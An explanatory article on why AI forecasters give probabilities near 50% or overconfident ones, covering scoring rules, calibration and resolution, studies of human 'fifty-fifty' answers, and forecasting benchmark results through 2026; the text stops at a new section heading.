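# Hedging toward fifty percent: why trained AI assistants give noncommittal probabilities, and how to train them to commit

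## What makes a probability calibrated, informative or hedged?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer people, who now ask them how likely it is that a bill will pass, that a company will default, or that the assistant's own last answer was right. A model *hedges* when it states a probability closer to 50% than its evidence supports. Some researchers who test models as forecasters report that they hedge, and suspect that the cause is the training that turns a model into an assistant. A larger body of work finds that the same kind of model is overconfident. The two findings are compatible, but to see how, readers need to know which probability each one concerns and what would have made that probability a good one.

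*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a hedged forecast. The researchers trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to forecast and asked it whether the American politician Kevin McCarthy would resign from the House of Representatives by November 30, 2023. They also gave it news articles, some of them from November 30 itself, which stated that McCarthy had made no official announcement. The model listed reasons for and against, judged a resignation unlikely, added that the figure "should not be excessively confident in either direction", and answered 20%. The human forecasters' combined estimate that day was 1%. McCarthy did not resign by the deadline.

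Halawi and colleagues call this a hedge. It is one of five outputs they chose to print, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It could equally be called poor reasoning, because the model's text never accounts for how few hours remained. The definition covers both readings because it compares the probability with the evidence, regardless of what caused the gap between them.

A cautious number need not be a hedge, though. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, by FutureSearch, a company that benchmarks AI forecasters, describes a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that was asked in October 2025 whether New York's mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. The agent multiplied the primary's 1.1 million ballots by a historical ratio of 1.22 to get 1.34 million, called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and gave the event a 25% probability. The actual count passed two million.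 A margin of 40,000 ballots on a shaky ratio supports a probability somewhat above 50%, so the agent's answer contradicted its own calculation. A hedge would have been above 50% but closer to it than the calculation supported. The case also comes from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, where such errors are to be expected.

### Events and answers

An *event probability* is the stated chance that something in the world happens or is true. *Answer confidence* is the stated chance that the model's own answer to a question is correct. On a yes-or-no question, either can be converted into the other, so a 20% chance that McCarthy resigns is 80% confidence in the answer "no". This conversion doesn't work for open questions, where 50% confidence can be a fairly strong claim rather than a neutral midpoint. For example, when a programmer asks for the next line of a program, a model that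 gives its answer a 50% chance of being right is singling out one line from thousands of possible ones.

Stated probabilities are *underconfident* when they are systematically less extreme than the observed frequencies, and *overconfident* when they are more extreme. Event probabilities and answer confidence can err in opposite directions. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, complete thousands of single lines of code. When the model's average token probability for a line exceeded 90%, only 52% of the lines passed their tests. In *AIA Forecaster*, a technical report on a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) say that models pull event forecasts toward 0.5, so that an event with a true probability of 0.85 may get a forecast of 0.6.

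*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a comparison of people with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. When asked for probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100, the models rarely gave mid-range values and tended toward the two ends. It would therefore be too simple to conclude that models are cautious about events and confident about answers.

### Tokens, numbers and words

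A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To get a *token probability* for a yes-or-no question, a researcher asks the question, reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, and scales them to add up to 1. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does this for models that answer immediately. For reasoning models, it uses *verbalized confidence*, a probability that the model writes in its reply. If the reply does not have the expected format, the software records 0.5. This happened less than once in a thousand times, too rarely to matter in that paper, but if replies broke the format more often, the same rule could fill a dataset with values of 0.5 that no model wrote.

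When an answer has several tokens, their probabilities can be combined in more than one way. Spiess and colleagues compute both the average and the product. For a line of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.91, the average is 91% and the product is about 15%. They also ask the model to rate its own code in two ways, by writing a number and by answering "True" or "False". For the true-or-false answer, the measure is the probability of "True".

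The third place is ordinary language, such as "unlikely", "probably" or "it could go either way". Nobody can score a word before turning it into a number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests how models translate between the two by asking for the number a word expresses and, in another condition, for the word that fits a number.

A model can give different probabilities for the same event depending on how they are measured. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models a record of 64 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and varied the share of heads. They then measured the token probability of heads on the next toss and asked each model to estimate how many heads the next hundred tosses would bring. An ideal observer's two answers would imply the same probability of heads. For each measure they computed a slope, which is 1 if the answer follows the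 share of heads in the record and 0 if it ignores it. The slope for the token probability was 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The slopes for the estimates of the three smallest models were only 0.02, 0.20 and 0.32. When the researchers stated the coin's rate of heads instead of showing tosses, the estimates changed with that rate, but Llama's token probability barely did, with a slope of 0.01.

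A model that hasn't counted the heads in a record of coin flips may give nearly the same estimate for 25% heads as for 75%, which looks like hedging. This happened with at least one model, Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B. When it wrote out a count first, its estimate followed the record with a slope of 0.96. The larger Qwen3.8-27B had a slope of 0.97 without writing out a count. Anyone who reports that a model hedges therefore has to say how they obtained the probability and whether the model had a chance to work it out.

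### From base model to assistant

Much of the dispute concerns training, which happens in stages. Developers first train a network to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. This produces a *base model*, which continues a document in the way the text suggests and has no particular tendency to be helpful. Everything after that is *post-training*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations in which an assistant answers well. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict those preferences, and developers then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer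 matches the key or a program passes its tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With that reward, a correct answer gets the same score whether the model called it certain or a guess.

Companies mix and repeat these stages, and all of them affect the finished assistant, which is one reason to be careful with claims about causes. Alur and colleagues write that the pull toward 0.5 likely stems from RLHF, but they observed the output of finished models such as OpenAI's o3 and inferred which stage was responsible.

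### Counting and separating

A single event either happens or does not, so Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, distinguishes a forecast of 0.6 from one of 0.9 by counting outcomes over many events. About 60 of 100 events forecast at 0.6 should happen, and about 90 of 100 forecast at 0.9. *Calibration* is this agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. It is a property of a set of forecasts, so no single outcome can show that a forecast of 60% was wrong.

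The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the forecasts into bins of similar value, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it. For answer confidence, the observed frequency is the share of correct answers.

As Höltgen points out, calibrated forecasts let a user work out how many events to expect, but not which ones. *Resolution* is how far the forecasts separate the cases that happen from those that do not. A forecaster who always gives the overall frequency has perfect calibration and no resolution. Meteorologists, who worked most of this out, call calibrated forecasts "reliable", and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that reliable forecasts are not hard to produce if they don't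 have to be informative. Spiess and colleagues warn that a model can likewise get an ECE of about 0 by always giving the base rate (the overall share of correct answers) as its confidence.

The *Brier score* registers both qualities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, averaged over all forecasts:

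Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pₜ − yₜ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. The GPT-4 system's 20% forecast for McCarthy's resignation scored 0.04, and the crowd's 1% forecast scored 0.0001. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas. Group the forecasts by stated value. Let Pₖ be a stated value, nₖ the number of times the forecaster used it, fₖ the frequency with which the event then happened, and f the frequency over the whole set. Then

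Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − Pₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)²

uncertainty = f(1 − f)

Despite its name, the reliability term measures a lack of reliability, and a good forecaster wants it at zero. Resolution is subtracted, so more of it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and forecasters can't change it.

Suppose four forecasters answer a large number of questions. For half the questions the true chance is 0.9, for the other half it is 0.1, and the evidence shows which half each question belongs to. One forecaster says 0.5 to everything. The honest one says 0.9 or 0.1. The hedger sees the same evidence but says 0.6 or 0.4. The last rounds every answer to 1 or 0.

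| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Honest: 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Hedger: 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Certain: 1 or 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

On questions with a true chance of 0.9, the hedger says 0.6. The event happens nine times in ten, for a penalty of 0.4² = 0.16, and does not happen one time in ten, for a penalty of 0.6² = 0.36. The average penalty is 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.18, which matches the hedger's row, and by symmetry it is the same for the other half of the questions. The formulas also give 0.18, since reliability is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, resolution is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16, and 0.09 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.18. The forecaster who rounds to certainty is wrong one time in ten but still scores better than the hedger,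 because its forecasts are off from the true chance by 0.1 rather than 0.3, and the score squares that error.

Siegert's derivation gives the terms a practical meaning. Replacing each forecast with the observed frequency of the event after that forecast changes the hedger's 0.6 to 0.9 and its 0.4 to 0.1. This lowers the score from 0.18 to 0.09, and that drop is the reliability term. The resolution is the difference between the score of a constant base-rate forecast and the corrected score, 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. The hedger had the information but attached the wrong probabilities to it. The same correction changes nothing for a forecaster who always says 0.5, because that forecast already matches the observed frequency. Zhu and Ebert, two weather-forecasting scientists, state the general rule that statistical correction can always fix reliability and can never improve resolution.

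Always saying 50% and shading every forecast toward 50% are different faults, though a user may find both equally noncommittal. A calibration test detects the shading, but it gives the constant 50% the same perfect score as the honest forecaster. Only a measure that includes resolution can distinguish those two.

Even the shading can go undetected if the calibration test is the wrong one. Höltgen prefers a broad definition on which forecasts are calibrated over a set if they add up to the number of events that occur. For a hundred of the questions above, half of each kind, the hedger's forecasts add up to 50, which is also the expected number of events, so the hedger passes. Its fault appears only when we group the forecasts by stated value, as ECE and Murphy's formula do.

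Always stating 50% is perfectly calibrated in the worked example because half of the events happen. Spiess and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 solved about 72% of the problems in MBPP, a set of programming exercises. Always stating 72% confidence there would score 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20. Always stating 50% would score 0.25, of which about 0.05 is calibration error. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare, so researchers often convert them into a *skill score*, the share of the unskilled forecaster's score that a forecaster removes. In the worked example, the honest forecaster's skill score is 0.64 and the hedger's is 0.28.

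Commitment also brings larger penalties on individual misses, which average scores hide. When the honest forecaster says 0.9 and the event doesn't happen, its penalty is 0.81, while the hedger's is 0.36. A single forecast does worse than 0.25 only if it was on the wrong side of 50%, and the honest forecaster will be there on a tenth of the questions even though it made no mistake. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested agents built on eight frontier models on 287 questions and found that on about a quarter of them the agents did worse on average than a constant 0.5. Any forecaster that commits is bound to have some such questions, so this result alone is not a reason to say 50% more often. To judge whether a quarter is too many, we would need to know what the evidence supported.

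### When 50% is the right answer

Whether a probability is right depends on the information available to the person giving it. Höltgen illustrates this with gambling. People give each face of a fair die the same probability because a throw is too chaotic for them to do better, but in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than equal odds and used it in casinos. Equal odds were right only for players without the device. Likewise, 50% is the right answer to a yes-or-no question when the evidence available to the model favors neither side, even if someone with more information could say 95%.

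Missing evidence is the plainest case. *LEAP* (2026) presents a forecasting system in which a language model judges pieces of evidence one at a time and a fixed calculation combines the judgments. In one example, the filtering removed all the evidence, and the system gave every option the same probability. A model that answered the same question in one go put most of its probability on a wrong option.

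Balanced evidence is probably more common. Halawi and colleagues looked separately at the questions on which the human crowd stood between 30% and 70%. The crowd's Brier score on these was 0.240, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%, against 0.149 over the whole test set. These questions were toss-ups, or close to it, for a well-informed group. A model that stays near 50% on such questions is not hedging, and they accounted for about half of all the forecasts in the test.

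The outcome also doesn't show whether a forecast was hedged. In one of the traces that Alur and colleagues print as an example of hedging, o3 estimates the probability that an index of American corporate bonds would rise over a month. The model found that the index had risen in about 61% of past months, started at 62%, lowered that by two points because of interest rates and the election, and answered 60%. The index rose, but 60% was within a point of the base rate, so it is hardly a hedge by the definition used here.

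A reader who sees "50%" also cannot tell whether it reflects good evidence of an even chance or almost no information. Li and colleagues compare an observer who has seen one head in two tosses with one who has seen twenty in forty. If neither started with any view of the coin, both should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%. If that toss comes up heads, the first observer should move to 60%, but the second only to about 51%.

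### "Fifty-fifty" as "no idea"

A person who answers 50% may mean an even chance or may mean "I have no idea." Several surveys that asked people for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, got far too many answers of exactly 50. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) traced the excess to the form of the question. When people could fill in a blank with any percentage, some wrote 50 to express that they had no idea, as in the phrase "fifty-fifty". When the researchers instead offered a scale with explicit response options, the excess disappeared.

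*Verbal and numerical expressions of probability* (Bruine de Bruin et al., 2000) examined who answers "50" and when, using a large sample of adolescents and adults. Children, less educated adults and people less comfortable with numbers gave that answer more often. People in general also gave it more often for events over which they felt little control. They gave it less often when asked what percentage of a population a risk affects, rather than about the risk to one person.

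Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) later tested this interpretation more directly in *Measuring risk perceptions*. They asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying over the next ten years, and then to say whether each figure was a good estimate or meant that they did not know. Respondents explained 50% as "don't know" more often than they did other figures. Figures explained as "don't know" were also worse as probabilities. They had less resolution, as forecasters call it, because they were more weakly related to the respondent's age, diseases and visits to specialists.

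In these studies, the answer format repeatedly affects how common fifty-fifty answers are. In a Dutch survey reported in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018), respondents answered 50% less often on a visual scale from 0 to 100% than when they filled in a blank. They also answered 0% and 100% less often, so part of the effect was a general move away from round figures. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found in an experiment with 1,202 participants that probabilities given in numbers, with or without words, were less prone to the fifty-fifty blip than probabilities given in words alone.

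*What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) presents two ways to correct data that already contain surplus 50s. Both estimate how many 50s a proper numeric scale would have produced and spread the rest over other values. The paper applies them to experts' judgments about groundwater pollution. These surveys of people cannot show whether a language model that writes "50%" means "no idea", but they do show that the way a question is asked can change how often people answer 50. That is reason enough to vary the format before attributing a model's 50s to its training.

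## Do language models hedge when they forecast events?

Researchers have suspected language models of hedging their forecasts since at least 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 did badly in a public tournament. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered the model in a three-month contest that attracted 843 forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. They used the contest's 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an Indian spacecraft would land a rover on the Moon. GPT-4 couldn't search for news, so they gave it the website's background text and told it to act as a "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional record in such tournaments. They compared its first answer with the median human forecast at the end of the same day.

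GPT-4's Brier score averaged 0.20, compared with 0.07 for the human crowd. With only 23 questions, 0.20 is not reliably better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Schoenegger and Park considered whether RLHF had pulled GPT-4's answers toward 50%. GPT-4's forecasts did vary less than the crowd's, with a spread relative to the midpoint of 42%, compared with 58% for the crowd. But a difference that large could easily arise by chance with so few questions (p = 0.47), and they concluded that their data did not support the idea.

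Even a reliable difference would not have shown hedging, because GPT-4's caution may have matched its limited accuracy. The model was on the right side of 50% on 16 of the 23 questions, or about 70%. A forecaster that is right that often and always assigns 70% to the outcome it favors scores 0.21 on average, almost exactly GPT-4's score. The crowd was on the right side 22 times, so it had better grounds for extreme forecasts.

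### Safety training, averaging or bad reasoning?

The claim that safety training makes models hedge comes from Halawi and colleagues. They tested 14 models, without giving them any news, on 914 questions from five forecasting sites. Most had Brier scores, where lower is better, of around 0.25 or worse. Always answering 50% scores exactly 0.25. Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.268 when it reasoned in writing first, so its forecasts must have strayed further from 50% than its knowledge warranted.

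Their full system did much better. It searched for news articles, summarized them, and collected six forecasts, three from GPT-4 and three from a version of GPT-4 that they had trained to forecast. It then combined the forecasts with a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging. The system scored 0.179, against 0.149 for the human crowd.

The shortfall was largest where the crowd was nearly certain. On a separate set of practice questions, the system beat the crowd when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, with a Brier score of 0.199 against 0.246, but this lead nearly disappeared on the final test. The system rarely gave low probabilities, and it improved more slowly than the crowd as deadlines approached and the evidence became more decisive. Halawi and colleagues hypothesized that safety training had made the model tend to hedge. In support, they report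 that on questions where the crowd was within five points of 0% or 100%, the system's accuracy was 7% higher but its Brier score was 0.04 worse. A system that picks the right side but gives it too low a probability would produce that combination.

They did not test the hypothesis, which would have required comparing a model before and after safety training. Their own design could also have made the model cautious. They prompted it to check itself for overconfidence and underconfidence and to consider how often such events happen. To build the training set for their forecasting model, they kept only forecasts that had beaten the crowd. To prevent overconfidence, they then discarded any forecast more than 15 points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's number. These filters leave few examples of justified certainty. When the crowd said 2%, for example, a forecast had to be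 below 2% to qualify if the event didn't happen, but could be anywhere from just above 2% up to 17% if it did.

In an online discussion with the researchers, readers proposed other explanations. One attributed the underconfidence partly to the trimmed mean, since an average of several forecasts is often less extreme than their combined information warrants. This reader asked about extremizing, or moving the average further from 50 percent, which the researchers had not tried. Another reader argued that the McCarthy forecast showed a failure to reason about how little time was left. The researchers called this a good point and warned against drawing strong conclusions from their hand-picked examples.

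Halawi and colleagues describe their forecasting system as "naturally well calibrated". Its remaining miscalibration was mostly underconfidence, since events with forecasts near 0% happened even less often than predicted and events with forecasts near 100% even more often. Standard recalibration methods did not improve its score, so there was little systematic shading toward 50% to remove. But a model can still avoid extreme numbers without harming its calibration if its errors offset each other. Suppose it gives 10% to equal numbers of two kinds of events, one where the evidence supports 2% and another where it supports 18%. Together, these events happen 10% of the time, so a calibration test would show no error, even though the model hedged on the first kind and was too bold about the second. The model lacks resolution because it gives the same forecast to events with different probabilities.

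Metaculus reported a similar pattern in 2024, when it compared bots with professional forecasters. The professionals sometimes gave probabilities below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to 50%. One commenter saw this as a sign that post-training had flattened the models' probabilities, but Metaculus knew of no entrant that used a base model, so the bots could not be compared with one. Alur and colleagues made the same complaint in 2025 about the models inside their AIA Forecaster. The professionals also scored better than the bots in 2024, so better judgment or information probably justified at least some of their more extreme forecasts. These results don't show how extreme the bots' forecasts should have been given their own evidence, and developers have long since replaced the models involved.

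### Overconfidence on market questions

Nel (2025) tested newer models and came to the opposite conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people trade on the outcomes of events. Nel gave five frontier models 300 of these questions, all of which resolved after October 1, 2025, later than any model's training data. The models saw each question and its description but no news. They answered yes or no and gave their confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was yes.

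Nel reports that all five models were overconfident, with expected calibration errors from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Only Opus 4.5 beat a constant forecast of the 40% base rate, and its skill score was just 0.057.

The largest of these errors are probably exaggerated. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once. It evidently reported its confidence in whichever answer it gave. The instructions made this mistake easy because they also said that a model that is 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time. When GPT-5.2 answered "no" with 95% confidence, Nel's calculation counted this as a 95% chance of yes. DeepSeek-V3.2 shows the same mismatch, with 204 answers of "no" and 42 numbers below 50. The two counts roughly agree only for Opus 4.5, at 191 and 177.

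Nel's average confidence figures are safer to use. A 20% chance of "yes" counts as 80% confidence in "no", so the figures are the same whether a model gave the chance of "yes" or its confidence in its own answer.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
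| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

Every model was still overconfident, though by much less than the calibration errors suggest. Opus 4.5's forecasts, which can be taken at face value, were too extreme at both ends of the scale, whereas a hedging model's forecasts would be too close to 50%. Of the 36 events it gave about a 5% chance, 19% happened, and of the 20 it gave about 95%, 70% happened.

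These models were answering questions about current events from memory, so they should have stayed closer to the base rate than a forecaster who had read the day's news. The result shows that they didn't allow enough for what they didn't know. It doesn't show whether they hedge when they have good evidence, as Halawi and colleagues had suspected. Nel, too, suggests human feedback as a cause, because people may rate confident-sounding answers more highly. RLHF has therefore been suspected of causing both overconfidence and hedging, but none of these three studies tested its effect.

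### All 1,417 questions

FutureSearch's BTF-2 benchmark provides a better test because its agents do their own research. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 1,417 yes-or-no questions, which were written in October 2025 and resolved by the end of that year. Agents search a fixed collection of web pages saved before the outcomes were known, so researchers can repeat the test without waiting for events or exposing the answers to the agents. According to FutureSearch, 27.3% of the questions resolved yes.

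The paper splits each agent's Brier score with Murphy's formula. It calls the reliability term "calibration" and the resolution term "refinement". The last column below is the square root of the calibration term, which gives the typical distance between a stated probability and the observed frequency.

| Agent | Brier score | Calibration term | Resolution | Typical gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
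| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 10 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 5 |

The calibration term limits how much systematic shading can have worsened an agent's score. If all of Opus 4.6's miscalibration were hedging, correcting it perfectly would lower its score only from 0.131 to 0.126. All of these agents have calibration terms far below the 0.09 of the hedger in the earlier worked example. They differ mainly in resolution, and the best calibrated of them, Grok, is the least accurate. Liptay and colleagues compare it to a meteorologist who always gives London's average chance of rain and never looks at a radar. Recalibrating Grok's probabilities would not improve its forecasts much.

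Liptay and colleagues plot how often events happened at each stated probability, and report that the leading agents' curves "sag", much like those of human forecasters on Metaculus and prediction markets. A curve that sags below the diagonal means that events happened less often than forecast. This looks like hedging at low probabilities, where events forecast at 30% might happen 20% of the time, but it is overconfidence at high ones, where events forecast at 80% might happen 70% of the time. A pull toward 50% would make low forecasts too high and high forecasts too low. If forecasts are too high across the scale, a simpler explanation is that the agents overestimated how likely events were to happen.

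An earlier test on nearly the same questions fits this explanation. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, although fewer than a third of the events happened. These averages alone don't show whether the models were pulled toward 50% or leaned toward yes in general, because most of the events were unlikely and either fault would raise the average. FutureSearch's strongest system at the time, which combines several runs and corrects for past miscalibration, avoided the problem almost entirely, with an average forecast that FutureSearch reports as 29.2%.

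That system scored 0.119, or 0.011 better than Opus 4.6 on the questions that both answered. Better resolution accounted for about twice as much of the gain as better calibration. Liptay and colleagues also had Gemini rank ten elements of good forecasting by how prominent they were in each agent's written reasoning. An analysis of how the forecast might turn out wrong ranked in the top three in 38% of the stronger system's explanations, compared with 10% of Opus 4.6's. The comparison isn't quite fair, because FutureSearch designed the structure of the stronger system's explanations but let the other agents write freely. Still, the better forecaster probably wouldn't devote more of its reasoning to doubts if excessive doubt were the agents' main weakness.

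How a model gets its evidence also affects its calibration. When the researchers gave all four models the same prepared research summaries instead of letting them search, Grok's calibration term rose from 0.003 to 0.020, GPT-5.4's from 0.010 to 0.026 and Opus 4.6's from 0.005 to 0.015. Gemini's stayed at 0.012. Liptay and colleagues could not explain the change. The same model can be several times more miscalibrated under a different research procedure, which suggests that miscalibration is not a fixed trait of a model.

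### The 130 worst forecasts

The best-known examples of recent models backing away from their own conclusions come from the same benchmark. Liptay and colleagues selected roughly the worst 5% of the Opus 4.6 agent's forecasts by Brier score and the 5% that compared worst with the stronger system, and kept only errors that the agent repeated in a second run. Expert human forecasters examined the resulting 130 forecasts. They judged most of them high-quality despite the outcomes, but found significant strategic reasoning errors in 24.

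In one type of error, an agent made a good forecast and then fell back on a more conservative prior, an expectation formed before looking at the particular evidence. In the New York turnout forecast, for example, the agent answered 25% even though its own projection put turnout just above the threshold. That figure was close to the share of all BTF-2 questions that resolved yes, as though the agent had answered for a typical question instead. FutureSearch says the agent "chickened out" of a conclusion it had worked out correctly.

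In two more of FutureSearch's examples, the agent's forecasts were even further from 50%. It gave an 8% chance that the United Nations Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, although it had recognized that the United States could sponsor a resolution endorsing its own peace plan. The Council adopted such a resolution on November 17. The agent also gave a 10% chance that the American or Venezuelan government would confirm direct contact between them, and Donald Trump telephoned Nicolás Maduro on November 21. If the evidence supported 30% in these cases, then 8% and 10% were too extreme. The agent was too sure that nothing would change. A model trained to move its forecasts away from 50% would have given even lower numbers and done worse.

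FutureSearch's remaining example is plain overconfidence. The agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% against the dollar by the end of the year. It wrote seven paragraphs on why the peso would fall and one bullet point on the possibility that an election eleven days away would reverse the decline. The governing party won, the peso rallied, and it ended the year only about 5% below its value at the time of the forecast.

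The case studies that Liptay and colleagues selected are also mixed. The agent gave a 72% chance of a new strike by Nigerian university staff because it treated a union leader's threats as a commitment, but the strike never happened. It gave a Brazilian environmental bill a 30% chance of passing without considering that Brazil was about to host a climate summit, and the bill passed. In a second run, it found information about the summit but still gave 35%, based on the bill's long history of delays. Of the published cases, this one comes closest to hedging despite good evidence, though the agent may simply have misjudged how much a summit matters to legislators.

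The way the researchers selected these forecasts limits what we can learn from them about how common hedging is. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of 200 events, about 20 will happen, and each of those 20 forecasts will score 0.81 and look like a blunder. Afterward, a reader can usually find a sentence in the reasoning that pointed the right way. Comparing the forecasts with those of a stronger system guards against some of this hindsight, so the experts' count of 24 is more informative than the full 130. FutureSearch calls the underconfident cases rare.

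Choosing the worst scores also tends to leave out real hedges. A forecast of 60% where the evidence supports 90% usually scores 0.16, which is too good to be selected. Finding hedging requires checking whether forecasts on the right side of 50% should have been closer to 0% or 100%. The complete calibration results include those forecasts and show fairly small errors for Opus 4.6, in a direction that a pull toward 50% doesn't fully explain.

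### AI forecasters in late 2026

Forecasting systems are now much more accurate than results from 2023 and 2024 suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, uses a benchmark of questions about future events. In the benchmark's original test, on 200 questions, expert forecasters clearly beat the best model. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system came from the start-up Cassi AI, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgment about one-off events.

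The institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024. AI systems have answered different questions since then, and the institute adjusts for this statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with human forecasts that stopped in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute itself says the adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

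Good results on ForecastBench's market questions are weak evidence of how far a system would commit on its own, because the benchmark gives forecasters the current market price, as Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line*. A system that copies the price will look well calibrated and suitably bold without making its own judgment. By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it.

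Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, which makes its contests more useful here. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the margin between a team of professionals and a team of the ten best bots for each season. The bots trailed by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024, 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026, and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 margin is indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935).

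On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. If the professionals correctly say 95% and the bots hedge to 80%, the bots lose about 17 points in the 95% of cases where the event happens and gain about 139 in the rest, for an average loss of about 9 points. Hedging that heavily on most questions is hard to reconcile with a gap of 0.26, unless the bots had much better information. Milder hedging, or hedging on only a few questions, could easily go unnoticed.

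The result also applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 entrants trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The top entries are usually purpose-built systems that run several searches and combine many forecasts, so their record does not show what an ordinary assistant will say in a chat.

Other observers agree that the gap has mostly closed. By August 2026, de Neufville (2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*), who works with an AI forecasting company, counted AI agents in five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, where bots and people answer the same questions. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Alexander (2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*) wrote in November that specialized systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting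 questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind those systems.

Most of these rankings focus on accuracy rather than calibration. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* compares eight forecasting benchmarks and gives only three full marks for revealing calibration: Prophet Arena, BTF-2 and its own. A model could rise in the rankings through better information, better use of the probability scale, or both.

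On the 2,015 yes-or-no questions in BTF-3, FutureSearch's newest benchmark, Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate single model. FutureSearch reports a Brier score of 0.116 for Opus 5, 0.130 for Claude Opus 4.8, and 0.137 for GPT-6 Astra at a low effort setting. Opus 5 also made fewer forecasts at or beyond 98% certainty than most of the other models. FutureSearch counted these forecasts as one check on whether Opus 5 might have known the outcomes, because its training data ran almost up to the dates of the questions, and found no sign that it had. In its largest wins over the other models, Opus 5 had mostly been right to doubt that something would happen by a deadline. The same skepticism about change had badly hurt Opus 4.6's scores on the ceasefire and the telephone call.

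## How can hedging be told apart from justified uncertainty?

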